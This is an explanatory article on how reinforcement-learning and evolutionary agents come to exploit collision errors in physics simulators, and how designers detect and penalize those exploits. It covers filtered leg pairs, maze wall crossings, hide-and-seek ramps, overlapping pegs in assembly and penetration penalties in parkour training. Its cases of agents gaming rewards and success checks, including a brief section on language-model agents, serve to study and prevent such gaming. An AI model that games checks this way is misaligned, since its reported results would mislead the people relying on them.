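A designer can test a selected set of body pairs, which is a compromise between feet-only collision shapes and testing every possible pair. The 29-joint G1 has 30 links, which form 406 pairs, excluding parent-child pairs. Testing the thigh, shin and foot of one leg against those of the other takes only 9 pairs. A version of the G1 model released for MJX in May 2025 tests selected pairs, using hand-designed collision shapes and a list of contact pairs.

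Turning collision checks back on between the legs stops them from overlapping, but a policy may still learn to bang them together. Many training programs therefore also subtract reward for contact between selected links. *Visual Imitation Enables Contextual Humanoid Control* subtracts one unit of reward, before scaling, for each penalized link whose contact force exceeds a small threshold. This kind of penalty has no effect on a pair that the simulator doesn't check, because the simulator computes no contact force for it. A penalty based on the distance between the two links still works in that case.

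A policy usually acts less often than the simulator steps, for example once every four time steps. If the reward program reads the contact force only when the policy acts, it also misses any touch that begins and ends in between. For this reason, the training framework mjlab has kept a short history of self-collision forces since version 1.2.0, from March 2026, according to its *Changelog*. Its reward and termination functions read this history instead of the latest value.

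### Checking a policy in a second simulator

Many teams test a finished policy in a second simulator before they try it on a robot. *Humanoid-Gym* (2024) recommends MuJoCo for this because an adjusted MuJoCo model closely matched the behavior of two real humanoids. *Achieving Stable High-Speed Locomotion for Humanoid Robots with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) had no robot available and used MuJoCo instead, where a simulated XBot-L humanoid followed a 4 m/s command without falling. *Walk the PLANC* (2026) moved its policies into a MuJoCo environment with separately chosen dynamics, contact models and motor responses, where some weakened versions of the method stepped irregularly. Zakka and colleagues use the Gazebo simulator through the same software interface as the real robot.

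Running a policy in a second simulator is a good way to find policies that depend on one simulator's friction or motors. It can reveal legs that pass through each other only if the second simulator tests the legs against each other. If both robot models have collision shapes only on the feet, a gait with intersecting shins looks equally good in both. If the second model does include collision shapes for the legs and the robot falls, the cause could still be a difference in friction or motor response.

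A check inside the original simulator separates these causes:

1. Run the finished policy over the full range of commands and record the joint angles.
2. Put the recorded poses into a robot model with full collision shapes, and compute the distance between links whose contact is switched off, except parent and child. MuJoCo has a function, `mj_geomDistance`, that does this for two chosen shapes.
3. Restore the pairs whose distance was negative, and run the policy again with everything else unchanged.

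The distances show whether the limbs crossed, and the second run shows what happens when they cannot.

### Is a crossing gait an exploit?

A collision exploit is a behavior that reward or selection has reinforced because it benefits from a collision error. It is debatable whether a filtered pair involves an error, because the simulator follows a documented rule that the designer wrote and gives the same result in every run. A policy that tunnels may need the right speed and starting position, but a leg can pass through a filtered leg at any speed. Calling this an exploit can lead an engineer to check the time step or the solver when the fix is a line in the model file.

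The argument for calling this an exploit rests on what the designer intended. Skipping collision tests between a thigh and its shin fits the real robot, because those parts meet at the knee. When a designer skips tests between the two shins, it is usually because they assume the legs will stay apart or decide that testing them takes too much computation. They don't intend the legs to be able to pass through each other. If a policy earns reward with a gait that does this, it has benefited from a false assumption about the robot. The real legs would hit each other, as they would if the gait had relied on tunneling.

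Passing its legs through each other can plausibly help a robot. In the example with legs 10 cm thick, one leg must pass the other with at least 10 cm between their centers if the simulator tests them for collision. If it doesn't, the robot can swing both legs in a single plane and place its feet on one line, which reduces sideways motion and might save some torque.

An engineer can test whether the policy gained reward from crossing its legs by training new policies with the pair's collision check on, from the same starting conditions. If they reach the same total reward with legs that stay apart, the crossing was incidental, and "modeling error" describes it better than "exploit". If their reward stays lower, the old gait benefited from the missing contact, and calling it an exploit is reasonable even though the simulator worked as configured. Replaying the old policy with the pair restored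 is not enough, because a policy trained without leg contact may stumble even if crossing earned it no reward.

The comparison is harder to interpret when the added shapes also touch the floor. GitHub user tom57-design adapted a motion planner to the G1 and covered both legs with capsules. The planner then moved the robot on its knees and toes. This gait is impossible with shapes only on the feet, because the floor does not support the knees. The fuller model correctly lets the knees rest on the floor, as they could on a real robot, but this was not the walk the user wanted.

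## How a collision error becomes a learned strategy

Most collision errors never turn into strategies. If a body slips through a wall once and training never reinforces the motion that caused it, the policy stays as it was. The claim that a learning agent will come to rely on an error rests on four premises:

1. The agent can cause the error through its own actions.
2. The error occurs often enough in training for the agent to learn from it.
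3. The error earns more reward than the behavior the designer had in mind.
4. No penalty cancels that gain.

Each premise can fail, so a designer can block an exploit by breaking any one of them.

### An error within the agent's reach

A policy cannot learn to use an error that it cannot cause. In LIBERO, the objects that start inside the floor come to rest before the policy acts, so no policy affects how they settle. A robot's speed limit can also prevent some errors. The ball in the earlier tunneling example cannot pass through its wall below 3 m/s, so a robot that can throw it at no more than 1 m/s cannot make it tunnel.

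Designers can easily underestimate what an agent can do because they tend to consider only its motors. An agent can also speed up an object by dropping it from a height, or wedge one object against another. If the learning process chooses the body's shape too, it may even change the simulator's settings, as happened with the soft robots described below.

An agent may find a collision error during training even if the error requires a very precise pose. Suppose the error occurs only when eight joint angles are each within a particular tenth of their range. A random pose meets all eight conditions once in 100 million tries on average, which is not negligible over the many steps of a long training run.

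### Rare events in long training

If an error occurs once in a million steps, a run of a billion steps contains about 1,000 occurrences. The chance of meeting it at least once in $N$ steps, when each step has probability $p$, is

$$1 - (1-p)^N \approx 1 - e^{-pN}.$$

An error with a one-in-a-million chance of occurring at each step would have a 63 percent chance of occurring at least once in a million steps, and a more than 99.99 percent chance in ten million. Even the pose that needs eight angles to line up would occur about ten times in a billion steps.

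Some experiments are much longer. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo. The agents needed 31.7 billion steps to reach the fourth of six stages of strategy. The fifth appeared after 380 million episodes of 240 steps, or about 91 billion steps. By then, an error with a one-in-a-million chance of occurring at each step would have occurred about 91,000 times.

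Meeting an error is not the same as learning from it, though. If episodes last 1,000 steps, 1,000 occurrences in a billion steps affect only one episode in a thousand. The simplest kind of reinforcement learning shows what follows. Let the policy attempt the trick with probability $q = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, where $\theta$ is a number that training adjusts, and let an attempt earn $\Delta$ more reward than the alternative. If training moves $\theta$ in the direction that raises the average reward, at learning rate $\alpha$, then

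$$\frac{dq}{dt} = \alpha\,\Delta\,q^2(1-q)^2.$$

The equation has one factor of $q$ because the agent learns only from the attempts it makes, and another because a given change in $\theta$ hardly moves a probability close to zero. Under this equation, $q$ takes about ten times as long to rise from 0.1 to 0.2 percent as from 1 to 2 percent. An exploit can therefore stay very rare for most of a training run and then spread quickly, and an engineer who watches only the early videos would miss it.

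While the exploit is still rare, the policy also becomes less random, so it may stop making the odd movements that caused the error. Training methods that search more widely counteract this. *Go-Explore*, an algorithm for games in which rewards are hard to find, played the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where a specific sequence of actions lets the player stay in a treasure room indefinitely. *Go-Explore* (2019) reports that in 51 of the 57 runs that solved the first level, the highest-scoring attempt used this little-known bug. The bug requires the same kind of precise, unlikely behavior as a collision exploit, though it is not a collision error.

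Human demonstrations do not reliably keep agents from exploiting such errors either. In *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems* (2019), agents trained partly on demonstrations had to hold a key against a sensor. They learned to press the key in a precise way that kept the sensor active after the key stopped touching it. None of the human demonstrators had done this, and the agents scored higher than any human.

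A stronger learner can also find errors that weaker ones missed. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 surprising results, describes an agent for the dungeon game NetHack that had to find a character called the Oracle. The agent stayed on the first level, ate a yellow mold and hallucinated until a nearby monster looked like the Oracle, and the success check accepted the monster. Earlier algorithms had not found this trick in the same environment, so one algorithm's failure to find an exploitable error is weak evidence that an environment has none.

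### What a shortcut is worth

Most training programs discount future reward. A reward of 1 that arrives after $T$ steps counts as $\gamma^T$, where $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1, often 0.99. Suppose an agent earns 1 for reaching a goal behind a wall, which takes 400 steps if it goes around the wall and 50 if it goes through. With $\gamma = 0.99$, going around is worth $0.99^{400} \approx 0.018$ and going through is worth $0.99^{50} \approx 0.605$, about 34 times as much.

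The shortcut may fail, however. If it works with probability $p$, and a failed attempt forfeits everything, trying it pays when $0.605\,p > 0.018$, which means when $p$ exceeds about 3 percent. In general the threshold is

$$p^* = \gamma^{\,T_{\text{around}} - T_{\text{through}}},$$

which depends only on the number of steps saved and the discount factor.

| Discount factor | Value of the detour | Value of the shortcut | Success rate needed |
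|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.018 | 0.605 | 3% |
| 0.995 | 0.135 | 0.778 | 17% |
| 0.999 | 0.670 | 0.951 | 70% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | never pays |

The main objection to the third premise is in the last rows. The 3 percent figure depends largely on heavy discounting, and an agent that does not discount future reward gains nothing by risking it on a wall. But the calculation is also pessimistic, since it assumes that a failed attempt ends the episode. If the wall merely bounces the agent back, so that a failure loses only 20 steps and the agent can still walk around, then with $\gamma = 0.99$ the attempt is worthwhile once it works about 0.6 percent of the time.

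The reward function can also lead the agent to a place where collision detection can fail. If it rewards reducing the straight-line distance to the goal, an agent in a U-shaped corridor gets reward by pressing against the dividing wall, and it will spend much of its early training there.

Agents sometimes pass up an exploit when they can earn more reward without it. Dharna and colleagues describe a Minecraft agent that found a way to make a crafting table appear in its inventory without crafting it. The reward program counted this as success, but the table was useless, so the agent could not make the tools that earn more later. A version first trained on recordings of the opening minutes of human games crafted real tables and did not adopt the exploit. The researchers hypothesize that it had learned the legitimate method well enough to reach the larger rewards.

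### Penalties and their gaps

In hide-and-seek, each hider earns +1 per step while its whole team is hidden and −1 while a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers earn the opposite. The first 40 percent of each episode is a preparation phase without reward, leaving 144 rewarded steps. Baker and colleagues also subtract 10 from the reward of any agent that strays too far outside an 18 m square.

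According to Dharna and colleagues, an early version of the play area had no boundary, and hiders picked up a movable wall and ran away behind it forever. The researchers responded by adding walls and the penalty for leaving the play area. The penalty's strength depends on how often it applies. A team that stays hidden throughout scores 288 points more than one that is visible throughout, so a single 10-point penalty would not deter a team that could win by leaving, but a 10-point penalty at every step outside would.

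A penalty on position, like a penalty on the distance between two links, does not depend on the simulator reporting a contact, so the designer does not need to know how the agent got out. However, it covers only what the designer listed. In hide-and-seek, the penalty applies to agents but not to objects, so it does not cover the ramps described below.

A real wall supplies the penalty that was missing in simulation, but too late to change the policy, because training has already ended. Interconnects' *Setting ourselves up for exploitation*, an essay on reinforcement learning, says the gap between simulation and reality prevents some of the most exploitative behavior. This is true of the finished robot, which cannot walk through a real wall.

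### The ant that crossed maze walls

A bug report by abagaria, in *[Bug Report] Collision detection failure in Ant-UMaze*, comes close to showing the whole process. The agent, a simulated four-legged "ant" in a U-shaped maze, could get through the maze's walls. It did this rarely at first, then more and more reliably as training went on.

Two features of the training make this less surprising. The learning algorithm, TD3, stores past experience and trains on it repeatedly, so a rare crossing can influence many updates. The reward also included a novelty bonus for reaching states the agent had seldom visited. A common form of this bonus is $\beta/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the estimated number of earlier visits and $\beta$ sets the size. A state inside or just behind a wall has a small $n$ and so a large bonus, whether or not it brings the ant closer to the goal.

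The bonus shrinks to a tenth of its initial size after 100 visits and a hundredth after 10,000. If the crossings kept increasing after that, the ant must have gained something else from them, such as reaching less-visited parts of the maze or getting to the goal sooner. The report gives no counts, so we cannot tell which.

It also does not establish why the walls failed. The Farama Foundation, which maintains the maze, gives a simulation time step of 0.01 s for an older version. At that time step, a leg 10 cm thick would have to move at 10 m/s or more to skip even an infinitely thin wall. A walking ant is unlikely to reach that speed, though a flailing leg might. If version 5, which abagaria used, has a similar time step, tunneling is no more plausible than a contact force that is too weak to hold the body back or that pushes it toward the wrong side. A contact log of one crossing would distinguish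 these causes. The growing reliability of the crossings suggests that training reinforced them, so this is probably an exploit, though the underlying error is undiagnosed.

### Doors and floors in Obstacle Tower

Obstacle Tower is a Unity game in which an agent climbs a tower floor by floor. Some doors need a key, and one user found that an agent had learned to pass through these doors without one. If fetching the key takes 300 extra steps and the discount factor is 0.99, trying the door without it gives a higher expected return once that works about 5 percent of the time.

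A developer asked whether the agent could also do this in real time or only in the game's faster training mode, and whether it still worked in version 1.2. The speed could matter because a game that runs faster may move bodies further between collision checks. The user's report does not include the answers, so the cause is unknown.

The same game had another collision failure, which ended agents' episodes early. In the forum thread *Agent dies often for no reson?*, a user reports that an agent moving at random fell off the map after seven seconds, ending the episode, and that this happened all the time. A human player also reported falling through floors and dying, usually around levels 18 to 25. The developers could not reproduce the fault at first and suspected that it depended on the computer. Users saw it on Windows and Ubuntu, but one who tried macOS did not. The developers then isolated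 the cause, which they did not state in the thread, and released version 1.2 as the fix. A later post describes an agent that jumped, turned its camera constantly and fell through the floor, but does not mention the version.

In both failures the agent's body passed through something solid. Training would reinforce passing through the door, which led toward more reward, and discourage falling through the floor, which ended the episode. The falls therefore satisfy the first two premises but not the third. However, an agent may still learn to avoid the jumps and turns that precede a fall, even where the game requires them.

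### Creatures that evolved to use contact errors

Evolutionary algorithms can exploit a collision error more easily than reinforcement learning can, because they do not have to work out which movement earned the score. They score each creature as a whole, copy the best ones with small changes, and discard the rest. If the top fifth of a population reproduces and each parent leaves five offspring, a single creature that happens on the error can have 125 descendants in the third generation, provided that they inherit the trick.

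*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of such cases. In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved creatures made of connected blocks, along with the simple neural networks that moved them. When he selected them for jumping, some struck the corners of two of their own body parts together in a way that triggered a bug in the collision detection and response code, which threw them into the air. Sims fixed the bug, and later creatures moved by physically plausible means. The paper does not explain the bug further, so it is unclear whether the program computed a false depth, as PhysX did with the can, or responded too strongly to a real one.

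In one case from the collection, Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of cells. The simulator took smaller time steps for bodies with more cells, which it treated as less stable. Evolution therefore produced robots with only a few cells, which the simulator advanced in large steps. Their lowest cells sank into the ground between collision checks. The simulator then pushed these cells out with a strong upward force, and the robots used the energy from this push to vibrate and drift quickly across the ground.

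A simple model shows why the larger step pays. Suppose the ground pushes back like a spring of stiffness $k$. A body of mass $m$ comes down at speed $v$ just after a check, so it is already $vh$ deep at the next one. Ignoring gravity and damping, the spring force acts for one full step and changes the speed by

$$\Delta v = \frac{k h^2}{m}\,v.$$

If $kh^2/m$ is 3, the body goes from moving down at $v$ to moving up at $2v$, so it leaves the ground with four times its original kinetic energy. Halving the time step reduces $kh^2/m$ to 0.75, and a body that is again one full step deep leaves at only 1.1 times its original speed. Even with the larger step, a body only half as deep at the first check loses energy, leaving at half its original speed. Randomly timed landings would gain little energy, but selection keeps the robots whose rhythm happens to match the timing of the checks.

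Cheney and colleagues increased the damping on ground contact, which removes the energy gain, and raised the minimum size of a robot, which rules out the largest time steps. They also changed the time-step calculation so that bodies sank less deeply into the ground, which is the only one of these changes that addresses the error itself.

Lehman and colleagues also describe NERO, a 2005 video game in which players trained evolving robots to walk around walls. The robots evolved a wiggle that let them walk up the walls and over the top. The wiggle exploited a little-known bug in the Torque game engine, and the developers worked around the bug. Nothing passed through the wall, so a test only for overlaps would have missed the bug.

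### Ramps, boxes and hide-and-seek

The best-known case mixes several kinds of error. The hide-and-seek teams went through six stages. At first, seekers chased hiders. After about 25 million episodes, hiders learned to build shelters from boxes. After another 75 million, seekers learned to use ramps to get over the shelter walls, and about 10 million episodes later hiders learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there. Baker and colleagues expected this fourth stage to be the last. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that it had not known its environment supported some of the strategies.

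In the next stage, box surfing, seekers climbed a locked ramp, stepped onto a box and rode it to the shelter. An agent moves by applying a force to itself, whether or not it is touching the ground, so if it stands on a box and grips it, the force moves both. The fault lies in this movement rule, not in the contact between agent and box, which is correct even though the behavior looks like a contact error. The hiders responded by locking every box in advance.

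Packt Hub lists four surprising behaviors from OpenAI's account, and only two of them involve contact.

| Behavior | What made it possible | Collision error? |
|---|---|---|
| Hiders run away endlessly with a box | No penalty for leaving the play area | No |
| Seekers surf on a box | Agents can push themselves along while off the ground | No |
| Hiders remove ramps from the play area | Contact physics, not explained further | Yes |
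| Seekers run at a wall with a ramp and launch themselves upward | Not explained | Probably |

People usually describe the third behavior as pushing ramps through walls. OpenAI wrote that hiders "abuse the contact physics" to remove the ramps. Dharna and colleagues added in brackets that a hider pushed a ramp into a corner at just the right angle until it went through the wall. They checked many of their accounts with the researchers involved, so this detail may well be accurate, but it does not identify the mechanism. A ramp wedged into a corner touches two walls at once, and MuJoCo's soft contact yields under load. A contact too weak to stop a steady push would fit this account better than tunneling, which needs speed.

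The hiders' incentive to move ramps outside the walls is easier to reconstruct. A ramp there cannot help a seeker, whereas seekers could still use a locked ramp at the edge to climb onto boxes. Hiders avoided the penalty for leaving the play area as long as they stayed inside it themselves. They also had 96 steps to prepare while the seekers could not move.

### Language-model agents in simulated worlds

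Agents that start from a language model may find collision errors in a different way, because they make far fewer attempts. In *AgentGarten* (2026), such agents play hide-and-seek with one hider and one seeker. They see first-person images, act through short Python programs, and save what they learn in skill files. Hiders built a shelter from panels by round 4, and seekers crossed walls with a ramp by round 10. Both are intended uses of the objects. If a round lasted 240 steps, the chance of hitting an error by chance in ten rounds (2,400 steps) would be about 0.24 percent for an error that occurs once in a million steps.

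The second premise therefore mostly fails for errors that the agent would have to meet by accident, but it may hold in other ways. A language model that can read a simulator's manual or model files could notice an excluded body pair without a single collision. If the model only writes the reward or designs the machine, and reinforcement learning trains the controller, training again provides billions of steps in which to meet an error by accident. When a model revises a machine according to its simulated score, the design itself can also change how the simulator behaves, as with Cheney's evolving robots.

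Dharna and colleagues describe six cases in their chapter on foundation models (large general models, including language models), and none involves a collision error. The exploits involve checks on game items, labels for generated programs, and models that score text. This is limited evidence, since the collection was not meant to be complete and does not focus on physics.

### Accident, exploit or legitimate solution

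Lehman and colleagues distinguish unintended debugging, in which evolution exploits a bug, from valid solutions that nobody expected. Dharna and colleagues further divide exploits into those of a flawed reward and those of a flawed environment, but acknowledge that the boundary is fuzzy. The relevant questions for collision errors are whether a real body could do the same thing and whether training reinforced the behavior because it increased reward.

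An accident is an error that training has not reinforced, such as the falls in Obstacle Tower or the ejected cans that happened to land back in the basket. An exploit is a physically impossible behavior that has become more common because it earns reward. A legitimate solution is surprising but physically possible. For example, one six-legged robot, asked to walk without letting its feet touch the ground, flipped over and walked on its elbows, a gait that fixing the collision code would not remove.

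The two collections sometimes classify such cases differently. Lehman and colleagues count the elbow walk as a valid solution. Dharna and colleagues describe a humanoid that fell over and propelled itself with its hips, feet in the air. They class this as an exploit of a weak environment because it appeared once the researchers removed a rule that ended the episode after a fall. The classifications differ because they depend on what the designer meant to allow.

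A borderline case arises when the simulator correctly detects a contact but responds to it unrealistically. Suppose a navigation simulator lets a wheeled robot slide without friction along any wall it drives into. A robot that hits the wall at 30 degrees to its surface keeps 87 percent of its speed and needs no steering until the wall ends, whereas a real robot might stop or damage itself. The simulated robot never passes through the wall, but a policy that relies on sliding along walls still depends on a false response, just as an ant that passes through walls depends on a missed contact or a weak response. It makes sense to call this a contact exploit and to separate it from detection failures, because continuous collision detection would not change it.

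A collision error that becomes more frequent during training is usually a sign of an exploit, but the increase can have another cause. Suppose a simulated ant crosses a wall in 2 of its first 1,000 episodes and in 40 of 1,000 later on. It may have learned to cross, or only to run faster and hit every wall harder. A second training run can distinguish these explanations if it keeps the walls and the speed the same but removes any reward for being on the far side, including novelty bonuses. If crossings rise just as much, they are a by-product of running, and if they stay rare, the reward caused the increase.

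### Agents that look for holes on purpose

Game studios can use the same tendency for testing, since a learning agent can find a gap in a wall if going through it increases its reward. Lehman and colleagues trace part of this idea to a 1997 experiment by Robert Feldt, who evolved a controller for braking aircraft on a carrier. The controller produced forces so large that the number overflowed and the simulator sometimes recorded a force of zero, which earned a perfect score. This work led Feldt to propose using evolution to find software bugs.

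In one test level from *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a wall had no collision mesh, which opened a shortcut to the goal. A scripted agent followed the game's navigation mesh, a map of where characters are supposed to walk, and never found the shortcut. A reinforcement learning agent quickly found it and learned to walk through the wall. Heat maps of the agent's movement after 5 million steps, after 30 million and at the end of training show this route developing. In another level, the agent had to jump across two thin ledges to reach the goal, and it managed this only at the end of training.

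The scripted agent failed because its map marks the wall as solid, as the designer assumed, so it never tests the wall. The learning agent has no such map. The result comes from a small level with one hole planted on the way to a goal, so it shows that an agent can find this kind of hole, but not how many it would find in a finished game.

A test environment with known faults can measure how well a tester finds bugs. The designers of *Maze v0* deliberately switched on several. The agent can pass through some of the walls, which the program chooses at random in each run, and it can briefly slip out of the play area before it falls out of the world and starts again. Because the program sets which walls are open, a researcher can count how many the tester finds and how often it raises a false alarm. The random choice also prevents the tester from memorizing one gap.

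A testing agent's reward determines which holes it finds. An agent rewarded only for reaching a goal will ignore a gap that leads nowhere and learn to avoid a floor that drops it out of the world, although a player would want both repaired. An agent with a novelty bonus covers more of the level. The test log should record every fall, including those the agent later learns to avoid. The random agent in Obstacle Tower found the faulty floor within seconds, so it is worth running a few hours of random play before any training.

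One round of testing is rarely enough, because once a developer fixes the most rewarding exploit, the next best one becomes worth using. In hide-and-seek, after a boundary stopped hiders from running away forever, they learned to push ramps out through it.

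## Policies trained where bodies can overlap, and how overlap is penalized

In hide-and-seek, a hider could get a ramp through a wall only at a corner and at the right angle. Robots that learn to assemble parts encounter collision errors far more often, because their task is to press one part against another until it slides into place. *IndustReal* (Tang, Lin et al., 2023) trained a simulated robot arm to put pegs into holes and gears onto shafts with clearances of 0.5 to 0.6 mm. The simulation advanced in steps of 1/120 second, so a peg moving at 10 cm/s travels 0.83 mm between collision checks, more than the clearance.

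Tang and colleagues use Factory, a simulator that computes contact from the detailed geometry of the parts, using signed distance fields. They still consider some overlap unavoidable, especially when the simulation has to keep up with real time. A policy can therefore appear to insert a peg by pushing it partly through the material around the hole. The reward does not prevent this, because it rises as the peg nears its final position, whatever route it takes. Neither does the success check, which requires the peg's base to be within 3 mm of the bottom of the hole and reference points on the peg to be within 10 cm of their targets. A peg sunk into the wall of the hole could meet both conditions.

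### The simulation-aware policy update

Tang and colleagues left the physics alone and changed how much the policy learns from each episode. Their simulation-aware policy update works as follows, where the plug is the part that goes in and the socket is the part that receives it:

1. It samples 1,000 points on and inside the plug's mesh.
2. It places these points where the plug is relative to the socket.
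3. For every point that lies inside the socket's material, it computes the distance to the nearest socket surface.
4. It takes the largest of these distances as the overlap depth $d$.
5. If $d$ is more than 1 mm, it leaves the episode out of the policy update.
6. Otherwise, it multiplies the episode's return, which is its total reward, by

$$1 - \tanh\left(\frac{d}{\epsilon_d}\right),$$

where $\epsilon_d$ is a fixed scale. The factor is 1 without overlap, 0.24 when the depth equals the scale, and close to 0 for much deeper overlaps.

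Suppose the scale is 1 mm. In episode A, the robot aligns the peg and inserts it with at most 0.3 mm of overlap, for a return of 100. In episode B, it forces the peg through the rim with 1.4 mm of overlap, arrives sooner, and gets a return of 150. The table shows what each of four rules would give the policy to learn from.

| Rule | Episode A | Episode B |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 100 | 150 |
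| Filter only (drop above 1 mm) | 100 | dropped |
| Weight only | 71 | 17 |
| Filter and weight | 71 | dropped |

Without a correction, training favors the peg that went through the rim.

Multiplying the return by this weight penalizes overlap only if the return is positive. If both episodes had a return of −100, the weighted returns would be −71 and −11, and the episode with deeper overlap would score higher. *IndustReal* avoids this because its insertion reward is the negative logarithm of a distance in meters, which is positive for any distance below 1 m. Using the same weight with a reward that subtracts the distance to the goal would reward overlap.

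### Why the filter and the weight failed separately

Tang and colleagues trained peg-insertion policies under the four rules: no correction, the filter alone, the weight alone, and both together. They tested the policies in simulation with 5 random seeds and 1,000 trials per seed, measuring success under limits on overlap that ranged from 0.5 mm to no limit. Under the first three rules, success rates were at or below 40 percent with both the strictest limit and no limit. With the filter and the weight together, they were 84.9 to 87.6 percent across all the limits.

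The experiment is better evidence that overlap disrupts learning than that policies learned a reliable way to push pegs through the rim. Without a correction, the policies had a low success rate even when every success counted, however deep the overlap. A policy that had learned such a method should have scored well by that measure.

Tang and colleagues do not explain why the method needs both halves, but the arithmetic suggests some reasons. The filter's 1 mm limit is nearly twice the clearance. With the filter alone, an episode B with 0.9 mm of overlap would keep its full return of 150 and still beat episode A. The filter also gives the policy no reason to avoid deep overlaps, because dropped episodes have no effect on training.

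The effect of using the weight alone depends heavily on the scale, which the paper does not give. With a scale of 5 mm, episode A would count as 94 and episode B as 109, so the forced insertion would again score higher. With a small scale, the returns of most early attempts at the hole would shrink almost to nothing, because those attempts are clumsy and may overlap deeply. A robot that holds the peg just above the hole keeps its whole return, so the policy might learn to stay there. Adding the filter would remove the clumsiest attempts from training, so they would no longer train the policy to avoid the hole, and the weight would favor the cleaner attempts among the rest. This explanation fits the result, but testing it would require training with different limits and scales.

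Some details of the method are also unclear. The main description uses the deepest overlap among the sampled points, while the list of reward terms uses the mean. The program checks each episode for overlap, but its pseudocode takes a single pose of the plug and does not specify when that pose occurs. If it is the final pose, the check would miss a plug that cut through the rim and then settled in the hole.

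All four versions used the other two techniques from *IndustReal*, a reward based on signed distance fields and a curriculum that gradually raises the peg's starting height. With the filter and the weight but no curriculum, the success rate was 66.8 percent. How overlap was handled therefore mattered at least as much as the choice of starting positions.

Policies trained with the full method succeeded in 100 of 120 insertions of pegs, gears and electrical plugs on a real arm. Most failures came from parts slipping in the gripper or wedging in the socket. Real parts cannot overlap, so the successes did not depend on overlap. Tang and colleagues did not test the real arm with a policy trained without the update, so the update's contribution there is unknown.

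### Pegs that finished inside the wall

In *Midas*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) compared policies trained in Bullet with policies trained in their own simulator, also called Midas, whose contact method does not let surfaces cross. A gripper had to lower a cylinder with a 3.5 cm radius into a container with a 4 cm inner radius, so the cylinder fit only if its center was within 5 mm of the container's axis.

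The policy observed the cylinder's position and set the gripper's velocity in three directions. It earned reward for moving the cylinder down inside the container, plus a bonus of 100 to 200 for reaching the target depth, with a larger bonus for arriving sooner. The reward did not depend on contact, so it did not penalize pressing the cylinder into the wall.

After about 20 rounds of training, the policy in Midas succeeded more than 90 percent of the time and the one in Bullet about 75 percent. Chen and colleagues then ran 200 tests of each policy after 30 rounds and recorded the cylinder's final position in the successful ones. In Midas, every cylinder was within 5 mm of the axis. In Bullet, 95 percent were farther than that, so they were inside the container wall when the program counted them as successes. If the Bullet policy's success rate was still 75 percent, fewer than 4 percent of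 all its attempts ended in a clean insertion.

Midas would prevent overlap even with an untrained policy, so the absence of overlap there doesn't show that its policy was more careful. The cylinders in Midas finished close to the 5 mm limit, so they were probably pressing against the wall too. The finding about learning is that a Bullet policy could reach a respectable success rate while hardly ever doing the task.

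It is less certain that this is a collision exploit. Pushing through the wall saves the robot from aligning the cylinder and brings the bonus sooner, so the policy had a reason to learn it. But Chen and colleagues do not report whether the overlaps became more common during training, and they did not run the Bullet policy in Midas to see whether it relied on them. The cause of the overlap is also unclear, though a contact too weak to resist a steady push, as with the ramp in hide-and-seek, is more likely than tunneling.

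In a harder version, the cylinder had a radius of 3.9 cm, which left 1 mm of clearance. The policy trained in Midas succeeded in 85 percent of tests, and the one trained in Bullet in 2 of 100. This comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of overlap, because Bullet keeps a 1 mm collision margin that Chen and colleagues could not change. In a separate test without learning, a beam 5 mm wide fit into a 10 mm notch in Bullet, but beams of 9 and 9.9 mm did not. The margin may have closed the gap around the larger cylinder in the same way, so no policy could have done the task properly.

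In a third test, overlap produced a false grasp. When a gripper closed on a cup with walls about 2 mm thick, one jaw in Bullet went completely through the wall. The cup then stuck to the gripper and did not drop when the jaws opened.

### Permitting overlap on purpose

Some designers let robots pass through obstacles early in training and make the obstacles solid later. Zhuang, Fu and colleagues (2023) did this in *Robot Parkour Learning* to teach four-legged robots to climb boxes, leap over gaps, crawl under bars and squeeze through narrow slits. A robot about 26 cm tall will almost never get on top of a solid 40 cm box by chance. It learns nothing about climbing from bumping into the side, and its best option may be to stand still.

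Their method borrows from direct collocation, a way of planning motion in which an early draft may break the laws of physics and later drafts must break them less. In the first stage, obstacles exert no contact force, and the robot pays a penalty for being inside them:

$$r_{\text{penetrate}} = -\sum_p \big(\alpha_5\,\mathbb{1}[p] + \alpha_6\,d(p)\big)\,v_x.$$

The sum runs over sample points $p$ in the robot's collision shapes. $\mathbb{1}[p]$ is 1 if the point is inside an obstacle and 0 otherwise, $d(p)$ is its depth, and $v_x$ is the robot's forward speed. Within each skill, the two coefficients have the same value: 0.01 for climbing, 0.004 for leaping, 0.06 for crawling and 0.003 for squeezing through slits. The hips and shoulders contain more sample points because they house the motors, so the penalty for overlap is larger there.

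Suppose 50 points are inside a box at an average depth of 5 cm while the robot moves forward at 1 m/s. With depth in meters, the penalty used for climbing is 0.01 × (50 + 2.5) × 1, or about 0.53 per step. Almost all of it comes from the number of points, so the robot gains much more by getting a leg out of the box than by making a deep overlap shallower. A robot that waits in front of the box loses about 1 per step for missing its target speed of 1 m/s. Going through the box is therefore better than stopping but worse than going over it. A solid box would remove this intermediate option.

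The formula includes forward speed so that a robot can't reduce its total penalty by sprinting. At 50 decisions a second, crossing a box 0.8 m long takes 40 steps at 1 m/s and 20 steps at 2 m/s, so without the speed factor the faster robot would receive half the penalty. Multiplying by speed makes the totals equal, because 40 × 1 = 20 × 2.

With this factor, a robot that stands still inside the box receives no penalty, and one that backs up inside it earns a small bonus, though the reward for forward speed discourages both. *Humanoid Parkour Learning* (2024) uses a related penalty, each point's penetration depth times its speed, with a coefficient of 0.005. This penalty cannot become a bonus, and it still applies when a leg swings through an obstacle while the body stays in place. The obstacles in that paper are virtual regions near edges, which the simulated physics allows the robot to enter.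 The paper adds them because the robot tended to step on the edge when leaping, which left little room for motor error.

Zhuang and colleagues also made the obstacles harder as each robot improved. If a robot's average penalty was small enough, the difficulty of its next obstacle rose by 5 percent of the range between the easiest and hardest settings. For climbing, the boxes ranged from 20 to 45 cm tall, so a robot needed at least 20 increases to get from the shortest box to the tallest.

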